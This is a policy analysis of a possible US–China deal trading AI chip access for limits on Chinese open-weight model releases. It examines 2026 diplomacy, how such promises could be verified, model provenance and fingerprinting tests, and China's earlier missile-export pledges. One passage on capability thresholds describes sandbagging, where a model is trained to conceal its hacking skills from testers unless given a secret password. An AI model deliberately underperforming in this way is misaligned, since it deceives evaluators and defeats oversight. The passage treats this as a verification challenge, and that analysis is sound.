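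Bessent said on 20 November that no further restrictions on older Nvidia chips were needed. That may matter to Beijing. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told China Money Network (*Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties*, 2026) that China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". A promise of no new controls would be a smaller concession for Washington than shipping chips, but it would give China no additional compute.

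### What the two governments discussed in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI safety in Beijing in May but signed nothing. Stan reports that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said chip export controls had not come up. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that Bessent said after the meeting that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep "nonstate actors" from obtaining the models.

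Taken literally, that aim is incompatible with open weights, since any nonstate actor can download Kimi K3.1 Pro. Bessent may have been thinking of stolen closed models, since Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos the month before. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the two governments would hold talks on AI, but did not say that the talks would cover open models.

Open models had become a source of conflict by July. Trivium China's *US and China to clash over Chinese open models* (2026) reports that Bessent's threat over distillation included Entity List designations as well as sanctions. The headline of Li's *US-China AI rivalry, part 1* (2026) listed "open-source risks" among the subjects the September talks would confront. This is the clearest sign that anyone expected the talks to cover open models, but it was a press forecast, not a published agenda.

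Before the talks, Bessent described their subject as "shared risks" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). Bessent and Greer then met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in New York on 20 September. The Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). They had also planned to raise AI cyberattacks and the misuse of agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information on threats.

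Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. According to Stanciuc, Beijing has wanted to reopen those controls more consistently than any other issue. American officials were therefore willing to discuss the dangers that might lead them to ask China to limit open-weight releases, but not the most obvious thing they could offer in return.

Xi came to the White House four days later. That morning Trump posted that AI would be a big topic, but added, "I want to leave it exactly where it is." The summit nevertheless produced an agreement to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' wording, which mentions neither open-weight models nor chips. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"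 dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it was unclear what would count as an incident. The channel might help the two governments respond if a gang used a downloaded Chinese model to attack a hospital, but it would not stop the developer from publishing the next model.

The same week, speakers at the UN Security Council disagreed about open models. According to Roytburg, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then building ways to verify them. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, replied in effect that closed models can fail defenders. When Hugging Face was attacked, closed American models' safeguards blocked it from using them, so the company defended itself with an open Chinese model.

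Bessent came closer to discussing releases on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Chinese developers would be restraining releases if they adopted such tests and withheld the models that failed. But exchanging methods does not commit anyone to a pass mark, and Bessent did not offer chips in return for one.

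The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November was friendly but did not resolve the chip dispute. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says Xi called for more coordination against AI security risks and for keeping AI under human control. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports no new agreement on advanced technology. China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures if Washington does not resolve the dispute over the November rule.

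George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen for the summit, said that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chip controls (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, so they have a reason to bargain soon, but neither government has said that open-weight models will be part of the bargaining.

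### The Brookings case against the trade

MacCarthy and Schonander come closest to discussing this trade, and they reject it. Writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, they say the United States "should not even be contemplating" giving China more powerful chips in return for limits on its open-source models. They want the AI dialogue to be a regular exchange between technical experts, in which neither side makes its safety measures depend on the other's.

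They would include open models in these discussions as a technical problem, since researchers in both countries could work together on safeguards that survive fine-tuning. But they think pressing China to restrict its releases would be a mistake, because Beijing would see it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI in the name of safety. Such pressure would also fit badly with Washington's policy of encouraging American open models.

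Their precedent is Joe Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement about keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Each government already thought this was a good idea, so neither had to offer the other anything in return. That approach could work for filtering out knowledge of biological weapons, which is a small burden for developers, but it is less promising for withholding models with strong hacking skills.

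MacCarthy and Schonander also want to keep export controls out of the AI talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, agrees, even though McGuire would like the talks to produce some limits on Chinese AI development. If the two were combined, a quarrel over chips could stop officials from warning each other about an accident. An earlier AI meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, drifted into trade and politics because the United States sent technical experts while China sent mostly political and foreign policy officials.

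This is a good argument for two sets of talks, but it does not rule out the trade. Negotiators could settle chips and releases through the trade channel while technical experts kept comparing tests. Beijing might not resent a request for restraint if it got something it wanted in return. MacCarthy and Schonander themselves accept that release restrictions might enter the dialogue once the two sides trust each other more.

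### What Congress would allow

Trump could make most of these concessions without a vote in Congress. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the executive branch wide discretion over which chips need a licence and who gets one, and the administration used that discretion to allow H200 sales. Allowing more remote access would be even simpler, because the Commerce Department could approve data centres' applications or raise the limit when it revises the November rule. The department is taking comments on that rule until 19 January 2027.

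Congress can remove that discretion by law. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China much as it can block arms sales. In July MacCarthy and Schonander wrote that members were still seeking tough new limits on chip sales and on the use of American technology in data centres abroad. Trump could veto such a bill, and Congress would then need two-thirds of both houses to override him. The committee vote suggests that opposition to chip sales is broad enough to make an override conceivable.

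Congress can make a concession politically damaging without passing a new law. The Foreign Affairs Committee did this in November by publishing the number of chips approved for companies with military ties. The Democrats won the midterm elections that month and will control Congress from January. They could demand the licence records for any new deal and call Bessent and Lutnick to explain it. A sale of B200s to Alibaba would be easy to attack, while approval for a Malaysian data centre to keep its existing Chinese customers would attract less attention.

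## Could anyone tell whether the promise was being kept?

The United States would know within hours if a Chinese developer published weights it had promised to hold back, but it probably would not find out if the developer quietly gave a copy to a foreign government or a favoured customer. It would also struggle to tell, before a release, whether a model was capable enough for the promise to apply. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is no help as a precedent because, as MacCarthy and Schonander note, the two governments negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement, not whether each side would stick to it.

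### Public releases and private copies

Developers publish weights because they want people to notice. Hugging Face and ModelScope show new uploads to everyone, and a short program can check a company's page every few minutes. File-sharing networks, whose users download pieces of a file from one another, have no central list to watch. But a file that thousands of people are sharing soon comes up on public forums, where American officials can read about it.

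A private transfer leaves no such trace. An employee could carry a flagship model abroad on a hard drive, or a company could send it over an encrypted connection to its own subsidiary in Singapore. Sending it to the subsidiary might be legal, since China's draft export rules allow automatic licences in such cases. A developer with many foreign API customers also has good reason to run its models abroad. Once the files are in Singapore, the US government cannot easily tell whether another country's security service has also received a copy.

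*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) explains why it is hard to check a promise not to do something. A government can prove that it has an ability by demonstrating it, but proving that it lacks one, or that no team anywhere is doing a certain kind of work, takes a lot of evidence about everything else it has and does. Inspectors often deal with this by counting something scarce. If China had 100,000 advanced chips and inspectors could account for the work of 95,000, at most 5,000 could be doing secret work.

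Nobody can count weights this way, because copying them takes almost no effort and leaves the original in place. Harack and colleagues make a similar point about training data. A government could in theory control the data, but would find it extremely difficult to show that nobody had copied it.

The chips the United States would send are much easier to track. The methods in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) include video inspections of data centres and independent audits of how exporters vet their customers, which are both relatively established. Washington could therefore track its H200s fairly well while having almost no idea where the withheld weights were.

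### From one upload to thousands of copies

Suppose Moonshot had promised to hold back a model as big as Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights fill about 2.8 terabytes, and then uploaded it to Hugging Face at noon on a Monday in Beijing. The time needed to download it would depend on the connection:

| Connection | Time to download 2.8 terabytes |
|---|---|
| Data centre, 10 gigabits per second | 37 minutes |
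| Fast office, 1 gigabit per second | 6 hours |
| Ordinary home, 100 megabits per second | 2.6 days |

The first complete copies would therefore exist outside Moonshot before 1 p.m., around midnight in Washington. Anyone with a fast office connection could have finished the download by the time American officials got to work.

If Beijing ordered Moonshot to delete the page, the copies people had already downloaded would remain. If only ten people had kept one, and everyone with a copy passed it on to one new person every six hours, there would be 160 copies after a day and 2,560 after two. Real copying would be less regular, since few people have 2.8 terabytes to spare or the hardware to run such a model. But volunteers usually publish compressed versions within days, and these are faster to download. The 217-gigabyte version of GLM-5.3 takes about half an hour on the office connection.

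The early peak in interest suggests that much of the copying would happen soon after the upload, though Hugging Face's public download counter for each model covers the past month and so does not show the first few hours. When someone leaked Meta's first Llama model in 2023, people kept sharing the files after Meta sent takedown requests.

Detecting a breach would still be useful, because Washington could stop the next shipment of chips. Harack and colleagues list detection, deterrence and confidence among the purposes of verification. Developers have less reason to break the promise if they know everyone will see the upload, and those that keep it can show this every day by not publishing. But this protects only unreleased models, because a criminal who had already downloaded a model would still have it.

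### Could anyone detect a private transfer?

Researchers have worked out many ways to verify agreements on AI, but most concern the use of chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks for activities that occupy thousands of advanced chips for several months. These activities include training a flagship model but not copying one, which takes a storage drive and help from an insider.

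Even running the copy takes little hardware. About twenty H200s have enough memory for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a foreign ministry could keep them in a single room. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on an analysis suggesting that outsiders can detect sites with the equivalent of 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The H200 is about as fast as the H100, so the ministry's system would be roughly 500 times too small for that. Intelligence agencies can probably find smaller sites than researchers can, but they would need to know where to look.

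Three of the six layers rely on people instead of equipment, and these are the most relevant to a secret transfer:

- Whistleblowers could report it. Baker and colleagues consider such programmes simple and almost ready to use, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Very few people need to know about a copied file.
- Inspectors could interview employees and look for inconsistencies. This works only if the employees involved are bad liars.
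- Intelligence agencies could intercept messages or recruit someone inside the company. They need no permission from Beijing, but Washington might be unable to show its evidence without exposing the source.

Whistleblowing would be especially dangerous in China, where an engineer who told Americans about a secret transfer could easily face a national security charge. The agreement would need to protect people who reported violations, but Beijing seems very unlikely to accept an American hotline for Moonshot's staff.

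Monitoring equipment could help verify the promise if China allowed it into its data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic entering or leaving a group of AI chips. A device would compute and timestamp a hash of the traffic (a short code that changes if anyone alters the data). The developer would later have to show that its declared work accounted for all the recorded traffic. A 2.8-terabyte transfer to an unknown address would be hard to explain. But the device would not detect somebody copying the weights from a backup drive in another building.

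It might also be possible to lock the weights to particular hardware. Baker and colleagues suggest that security features in chips could keep a model encrypted so that only other approved chips could decrypt it. Chinese developers run their models on many kinds of chips, including Huawei's, and would have to adopt these features on all of them. Neither government would readily trust features designed by the other.

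Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful. They argue that physical inspections and other forms of access can often make up for technology that is not yet ready. That is reasonable for a large training run, which inspectors on site could hardly miss, but less convincing for a file copied between visits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes on-site inspections as usable today, but says they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

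### Tracing a model back to its developer

If an unknown company in Dubai published a model with nearly three trillion parameters, the model's size would be a clue to its origin, because very few organisations could have trained it. A provenance test, which checks statistically whether one model was derived from another, could narrow the search further.

The most reliable tests compare the models' weights. These start as random numbers, and training changes them but leaves traces of their starting values. The weights belong to layers of small computing units called neurons. If one model descends from another, the fifth neuron in a layer of the first will tend to resemble the fifth neuron in the same layer of the second. In unrelated models, a neuron's closest match could be anywhere in the layer. With only ten neurons, all ten would line up by chance about once in 3.6 million tries, and real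 layers have thousands.

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tried this on 21 models that shared the design of Meta's Llama 2. They compared all 210 pairs and correctly identified the 69 that were related. The method worked even on a model that its developers had trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 originally.

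Someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could shuffle its neurons, which defeats the simple test without changing the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues designed another test that realigns the neurons before comparing them. It identified every related pair they tried, including models with whole layers they had retrained from scratch. Unlike the simple test, it does not give exact error probabilities.

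But investigators need the weights of both models. If Moonshot has kept its promise, no American laboratory has the original to compare with the model from Dubai. Moonshot's older, published models would help only if the withheld model was built from them, because a model trained from a new random start would test as unrelated. Moonshot could give a neutral laboratory a hash of every model it withholds. The laboratory could then identify an exact copy without Moonshot revealing the weights, but changing a single weight would produce a different hash.

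### Tests that need only an API

If Moonshot sells access to the withheld model, investigators can compare models' answers instead of their weights. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) sent the same random prompts to pairs of models and counted how often both chose the same next token. They then checked whether models suspected of being related agreed significantly more often than unrelated models did.

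Across more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the relationships the researchers reported were real, and they found 80% to 90% of those that existed. At those rates, as many as one accusation in ten would be false, which is a poor basis for stopping a shipment of chips. False accusations almost disappeared when the researchers started with one suspected parent, as an investigator in Dubai probably would. But accuracy fell sharply when they had too few unrelated models for comparison. The largest model they tested had 4 billion parameters, about a seven-hundredth of Kimi K3.1 Pro's size, and they did not test deliberately disguised models.

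Newer methods control the errors better. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that identifies a small group of likely relatives instead of a single parent. In a trial with two real relatives among 50 candidates, the group included both relatives 96% of the time and contained 2.1 models on average. Such a result is useful for deciding whom to question, but a government would want more evidence before accusing Moonshot in public.

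Developers can also plant a fingerprint by training the model to give an odd reply to a secret prompt. They can later try the prompt on a suspect model. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of these methods, treats a fingerprint as harmless only if the model's output and test scores stay essentially the same. Companies would therefore give up little by using a fingerprint that meets this standard.

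It is less clear how well fingerprints survive changes to a model. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that light fine-tuning completely erased one existing type, Chain&Hash, while the new KinGuard fingerprint survived both fine-tuning and merging with another model. Another type, IF, was unreliable after fine-tuning and quickly disappeared in merging. But *DNF* (2026) reports that what appears to be the same IF method still worked 100% of the time after fine-tuning and survived merging well. Success evidently depends a lot on the model and on how testers alter it. A company that planned to cheat would not plant a fingerprint, or would remove it before giving the model away.

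### When the copy is a distilled one

A model distilled from Kimi has its own weights, so the two are independent under Zhu and colleagues' test. Investigators need a method for detecting the influence of one model's answers on another.

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that compares the suspected copy with an earlier version of itself. The test measures how well each version predicts text written by a possible teacher. If *L*(old) is the earlier version's average prediction error per token and *L*(new) is the suspected copy's, the score is *L*(old) − *L*(new). A high score means that training has made the model much better at predicting that teacher's text. The teacher with the highest score is the main suspect.

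When the researchers knew that one of the candidates was the teacher, they identified it correctly for all 19 small models they had distilled themselves and for seven publicly available models distilled from DeepSeek's R1. In one experiment, 32 examples from the teacher were enough to identify it.

It is harder to tell whether distillation took place at all. When the researchers set the method's threshold using other models with the same teacher, it was correct in 92.9% of cases involving the seven R1 models. For the models they had distilled themselves, accuracy fell to 60.5% when the teacher was new to the method. Setting a separate threshold for each teacher would help, but investigators may not know which teacher to prepare for.

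Developers can also make detection much harder by hiding their model's reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, without the reasoning, the method never identified R1 as the teacher. Many closed models show users only a summary of their reasoning, and if a withheld Chinese model did the same, investigators might have nothing useful to compare. The researchers also studied the simple case of one teacher used at the last stage of training, but real developers may combine several teachers.

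A distilled copy would probably not break the promise. If a French start-up bought API access to Kimi, trained a model on the answers and published that model's weights, Moonshot would still have kept its own weights private. Washington would lose some of the benefit it had traded compute for, but would have no grounds to blame Beijing.

### Who answers for a leak?

Even a perfect provenance test shows only that two models are related. In early 2024 someone anonymously posted a strong model called Miqu-70B. Zhu and colleagues later confirmed that it came from Meta's Llama 2, but Meta had not leaked it. The French company Mistral had adapted Llama 2 and shared the result with some customers. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of one of those customers was responsible, which no test of the weights could have shown.

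The model from Dubai would raise the same problem. Moonshot might have sold it, an employee might have stolen it, or a Chinese ministry might have set up the company so that it could deny involvement. Testing the model would give the same result in all three cases. Under the usual rule of international law, a state is responsible for a private company's action if the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Washington would need messages, payments or witnesses to show that.

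The two governments could write a stricter rule that makes China responsible for any withheld Chinese model that becomes public, however it gets out. This would give Beijing a strong reason to improve security at its AI companies. But a foreign hacker or an American opponent of the deal could then put China in breach by leaking a model, so Beijing would be unlikely to agree.

A more realistic rule would judge China by how it responds to a leak. It might have 30 days to investigate, share the findings and prosecute whoever was responsible. Putting a different fingerprint in each customer's copy would make this easier, since the fingerprint could show whose copy had leaked. The rule would also have to cover foreign subsidiaries and companies under Chinese control. Otherwise a developer could move a release to Singapore, as Manus did with its headquarters.

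### Why published models are easier to check

Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, and Stephen Casper, who worked on the *Deep Ignorance* filtering experiments, are more optimistic about verification. They argued in The Wire China in June 2026 that open-weight models are unusually well suited to cooperation between the US and China. Researchers anywhere can download a model and check whether it meets a standard, so neither government has to trust the other or put special equipment in its data centres.

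Loke and Casper propose starting with a technical working group instead of a formal treaty. Experts from both countries would meet regularly, with advice from leading developers, and might eventually agree on shared standards for high-risk open models. The group could also prepare the way for limits on dangerous abilities in both open and closed models. Loke and Casper accept that each government may be tempted to use safety standards against the other, and they think the work should focus on shared interests.

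Both countries already do some of this testing separately. CAISI has published five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI*. In China, a leading government-affiliated think tank has evaluated 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks.

The argument is right for standards that apply to published models. Suppose China agreed that its developers would remove knowledge of biological weapons from every open model. American researchers could download the next release, fine-tune it on biological texts and see how quickly the knowledge returned. If the developer disputed the result, a laboratory in Singapore could repeat the experiment on the same files.

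But the argument does not work for a promise to withhold a model. If Moonshot keeps its model private, outside researchers have nothing to download, and checking it is as hard as checking any closed model. They can confirm that the public page is empty, but they cannot tell who has a private copy. Loke and Casper draw this contrast between open and closed models too, and they propose shared standards, not an exchange of withheld models for chips.

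Their method also finds a violation only after the model is published. This might be acceptable for biological weapons if developers tried honestly to follow the standard and corrected mistakes in their next model. But the US government would want a model that can break into a hospital's network to be tested before publication.

### Checking a capability threshold

Arms inspectors have sometimes had simpler tests. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts. An AI model's hacking ability has no equivalent physical sign, so testers have to get the model to hack something.

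A model's test score depends partly on chance. Suppose the threshold is 85%, as in the earlier example, and the test has 100 independent tasks. A model with a true success rate of exactly 85% would usually score between 78% and 92%. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 81% and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash's 85.7% both fall within that range, so chance could decide which of them had to wait two years. Narrowing the range to two points on either side of 85% would take about 1,200 tasks, all new enough that the models had not seen the answers.

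The testers' skill is an even bigger problem. Japan's first test of GLM-5.3 badly underestimated the model because of the software settings. Harack and colleagues treat every test result as a lower limit on what a model can do, because users often keep discovering new abilities for months after a release. Someone with the weights can fine-tune the model on hacking exercises or connect it to other models and better tools. A model that scores 80% might reach 90% after a week of such work, even if the developer was honest.

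Some developers might lie, however. They normally want high scores to advertise, but a threshold would give them a reason to score low. A developer could train its model to hide its hacking skills unless the user entered a secret password. Researchers call this kind of deliberate underperformance sandbagging. Harack and colleagues warn that ordinary tests might miss it, and that even fine-tuning might not bring out the hidden skills.

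Testers could look for suspicious patterns, such as a model that writes excellent software but fails easy hacking tasks, although honest filtering of the training data could produce the same result. They could also set the limit well below the score that worries them. If 85% is dangerous, a limit of 70% would leave some room for fine-tuning and bad luck, but it would also rule out more harmless models, and China would have to give up more to keep the promise.

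It is much easier to check that a developer publishes the model that passed. The testers can record a hash of the files and compare it with a hash of the public download. This takes minutes and would stop a developer from submitting a weak version and releasing a strong one.

### Who would run the tests?

A Chinese government body would be Beijing's easiest choice of tester. It could demand the full weights, fine-tune them and keep the developer's secrets inside the country. Washington would have reason to distrust it, because a lenient tester could help Chinese companies keep publishing.

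Publication would provide some protection against this, though, because American researchers could test any model the body wrongly passed. Repeated mistakes of this kind would soon look deliberate. If the body failed a model, the developer would keep it private, as Washington wanted. A Chinese tester could therefore work fairly well over several releases, but the United States would have to accept the risk from the first model it wrongly passed.

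A joint body could catch the mistake before publication. Harack and colleagues suggest a data centre that both governments have checked, perhaps in a neutral country, where approved software could test a model without showing its weights to the other side. They think such a system could be working within a few years if governments made a serious effort. The joint body would also need to work quickly, because new flagship models come out every few months.

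Both governments would worry about what the tests revealed. American testers might want to keep their best hacking exercises secret, so that developers could not train on the answers. Chinese officials would want to see those exercises before allowing them to be run on an unreleased model. Harack and colleagues give the military example of a test that could reveal whether a model recognises a particular camouflage pattern. The developer could have the right to refuse a test, but frequent refusals would look like cheating. Each government might let assessors from neutral countries see more than it would show its rival.

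Outside testers could start sooner, as the British and American institutes showed with Kimi K3. A deal could require developers to offer API access for 30 days before publishing the weights, which would turn the gap that Moonshot already leaves into a proper testing period. The developer would need to switch off the model's safeguards for the testers and let them fine-tune the model on the developer's servers. Testers could later compare the version they tested with the public release, so a developer that gave them a weaker model would risk being caught.

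Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* describes a broader arrangement in which a neutral technical body would set standards covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Authorised auditors would test all models against them, including Chinese open ones. The United States could then bar companies such as Hugging Face from hosting foreign models that had not passed, which would give Chinese developers a reason to submit their models even without a treaty. However, as Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* acknowledges, American law would not reach offshore hosts.

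None of these testers would have complete access at first. The highest level of checking discussed in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* would include surprise inspections, hardware tests and continuous monitoring for deception, but the researchers who proposed it say it is not yet feasible. *How to Catch a GPU* also leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. For the next year or two, the most practical combination is probably a Chinese test with the full weights, an outside test through an API and a public check after release.

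### What each promise would leave hidden

These ratings are rough and assume that outsiders can use public websites and APIs but have no inspectors or equipment in Chinese data centres:

| Promise | Ease of checking | What outsiders can see | How soon | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban above a threshold | Easy for publication, very hard for private copies | Any public upload | Hours | Secret transfers, and the full ability of withheld models |
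| Release only within China | Hard | Leaks that reach public sites | Hours after a public leak | Copies that Chinese users pass abroad |
| Delay | Easy | Launch and publication dates | Hours | Private copies made during the delay |
| Release after testing | Moderate | Whether the public files match the tested ones, and how they perform | Minutes for the match, weeks for new tests | Abilities that testers failed to bring out |
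| Filtered training data | Moderate | What the published model knows and how fast it relearns the rest | Weeks after release | The training data itself |
| Advance notice | Very easy | Whether notice came before publication | The same day | Dangerous abilities that the notice left out |

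## How did China's earlier trades of export restraint turn out?

China has traded export restraint for access to American technology before, with mixed results. Between 1991 and 2000 it promised the United States three times to limit missile exports, and each time Washington lifted or waived sanctions. China may have stopped selling complete ballistic missiles, but its companies kept sending missile parts to Pakistan. Two later bargains, over TikTok and rare earths, have held up better so far. But in both, China agreed to allow exports, which is easier to check than a promise to restrict them.

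### Satellites for missile restraint

The missile promises all referred to the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a set of voluntary guidelines from 1987. Its strictest limits apply to missiles that can carry a payload of at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Wolfsthal (1994), in *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation*, explains that 500 kilograms was the estimated minimum weight of a country's first nuclear weapon, and that 300 kilometres was the range of the Soviet Scud-B, the most widely exported ballistic missile. China did not help write the guidelines and was not a member.

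In the spring of 1991, American intelligence saw launchers for a new Chinese missile, the M-11, in Pakistan. In June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, President George H. W. Bush's administration stopped licensing exports to China of high-speed computers, which can help with missile tests, and satellites for launch on Chinese rockets. China wanted the launches for prestige as well as money, and a launch into high orbit cost about $40 million to $50 million.

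Secretary of State James Baker went to Beijing that November to seek a settlement. At a press conference with no Chinese official present, he said China intended to observe the MTCR guidelines and that the Americans understood this to cover the M-11. China's foreign ministry said only that China "may consider observing" them. Washington asked for a firmer commitment, and on 1 February 1992 Foreign Minister Qian Qichen sent Baker a letter. Four years later, neither government had published it. Three weeks after the letter, the US Department of State's *China's Adherence to Missile Control Guidelines* (1992) announced the plan to lift the sanctions. In March American companies could again apply to sell computers and satellites to China, according to a text that the Federation of American Scientists has preserved.

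By December 1992 the press had reported that American intelligence had seen perhaps two dozen M-11s in Pakistan. Wolfsthal suggests that China may have sent M-11 equipment in response to the American decision that year to sell 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan, which Beijing considered a breach of a 1982 promise. If so, the missile deal failed because of a separate dispute over arms sales to Taiwan.

In August 1993 the Clinton administration imposed sanctions on 11 Chinese state bodies for shipping M-11 missile parts. The State Department's spokesman estimated that the sanctions would affect $400 million to $500 million of trade a year, according to another text from the Federation of American Scientists. American satellite makers, including Hughes, lobbied against the sanctions, and within days the administration was offering to negotiate an end to them.

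The second deal was a joint statement that Qian and Secretary of State Warren Christopher signed in October 1994. China agreed not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kilograms to 300 kilometres, and the United States waived the 1993 sanctions. By June 1995 there were reports that the CIA had found new deliveries of missile parts to Pakistan.

China made its third promise on 21 November 2000. It pledged not to help any country develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and to publish a list of missile-related goods that needed an export licence (Scoblic 2000, *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*). Less than an hour later, the State Department said it would resume processing applications to launch American satellites on Chinese rockets. It also waived sanctions for past Chinese help to missile programmes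 in Pakistan and Iran. The American statement, which Outlook India printed, describes the waiver as given in return for China's commitment, so there is little doubt that this was a trade.

The past help included complete M-11 missiles. The Clinton administration took eight years to determine this, then waived the penalties in exchange for another pledge (Kan 2015, *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*).

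The United States imposed new sanctions about nine months after the pledge. A Chinese company delivered 12 shipments of parts for two Pakistani missiles in early 2001, according to a newspaper report that Kan cites. On 1 September the George W. Bush administration put sanctions on China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation and blocked satellite exports again. Within a year, the Congressional Research Service (2002) counted five rounds of sanctions under Bush for Chinese sales to Pakistan and Iran, some of them for chemical weapons and cruise missiles. China published its export control list in August 2002, 21 months after it had promised to do so "at an early date".

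### Different readings of the missile promises

The two governments disagreed for years about whether the M-11 was covered. China argued that the missile fell below the 300-kilometre limit because it could fly about 280 kilometres with an 800-kilogram payload. American officials replied that it would fly farther than 300 kilometres with a 500-kilogram payload. The 1994 statement adopted the American method by using the phrase "inherently capable", but Wolfsthal points out that Chinese officials never said that the phrase applied to the M-11.

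A capability threshold for AI models would invite the same dispute, since fine-tuning could push a model released just below the limit above it. China could argue that the model was within the limit when published, and the United States could argue that it was inherently capable of exceeding it. Negotiators would have to agree in advance how much fine-tuning testers should do.

Missile parts caused even more trouble than missile range. China's 1994 promise not to export missiles did not mention missile technology, although Washington had imposed both earlier rounds of sanctions over that technology. The MTCR consists of a general policy, the Guidelines, and a list of controlled goods, the Annex, and the American government was evidently unsure whether China had accepted both. A 1996 State Department fact sheet described China as committed to both, but in September 2000 a Senate committee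 reported that the department had told Congress that China had accepted only the Guidelines.

Meanwhile, American intelligence agencies believed that China was supplying blueprints and equipment for a missile factory in Rawalpindi, according to press reports. China called this groundless. A factory could matter more in the long run than a few dozen missiles, since Pakistan would no longer need to import missiles. Chinese AI developers could similarly keep a narrow promise about weights and still publish their training code and a detailed account of their methods, or help a foreign company train its own model.

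American officials also found it hard to conclude that China had broken its word. Most of the intelligence agencies reportedly believed that more than 30 M-11 missiles were in storage at Pakistan's Sargodha air base. Their evidence included intercepted messages and satellite photographs of crates, but no photograph of a missile outside its crate. American law required harsher sanctions for complete missiles than for parts, so American companies that stood to lose sales and some officials who wanted China's help with North Korea had reasons to ask for better proof.

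The missile deals had some value. Syria had reportedly paid a deposit in 1988 for the M-9, a longer-range Chinese missile, but by 1996 there was no public sign that the sale was going ahead. The sanctions may have had little to do with this, because China had told the White House in 1989 that it was not planning such sales. The three promises also became more specific over time, and the last one eventually led to Chinese regulations. But the main result was that China moved from selling missiles to helping other countries make them. Chinese companies were still supplying missile-related goods to Pakistan in 2011, according to an American intelligence report that Kan cites.

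### TikTok and the 2020 catalogue

The TikTok case is better evidence of how Beijing uses its export catalogue. In August 2020 President Trump ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. On 28 August China's Commerce Ministry revised the catalogue. CSET's *Revisions to the Content of the Catalog of Prohibited or Restricted Technology* (2020) translates one of the new restricted items as "personalized recommendation technology based on data analysis", which describes the algorithm that chooses which videos a TikTok user sees. ByteDance then needed Beijing's permission to sell the algorithm to an American buyer.

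The ministry denied that it had any company in mind. It had added 23 restricted technologies, according to CGTN's *China* (2020), and most had nothing to do with TikTok. But the day after the revision came out, the state news agency Xinhua quoted a trade professor, Cui Fan, as saying that two of the new items might involve ByteDance. CSET's translator saw this as a way to signal opposition to the sale while leaving Beijing free to change its mind. The ministry has since made the same denial about the October 2026 draft catalogue, and the TikTok case is a good reason not to treat that denial as conclusive.

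Beijing held its veto over TikTok's algorithm for five years. In 2023, ByteDance offered to store American data in the United States and let American officials examine its code (Gordon 2026, *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*). Congress instead passed a law in 2024 that required a sale or a ban. When the deadline arrived in January 2025, Trump extended it.

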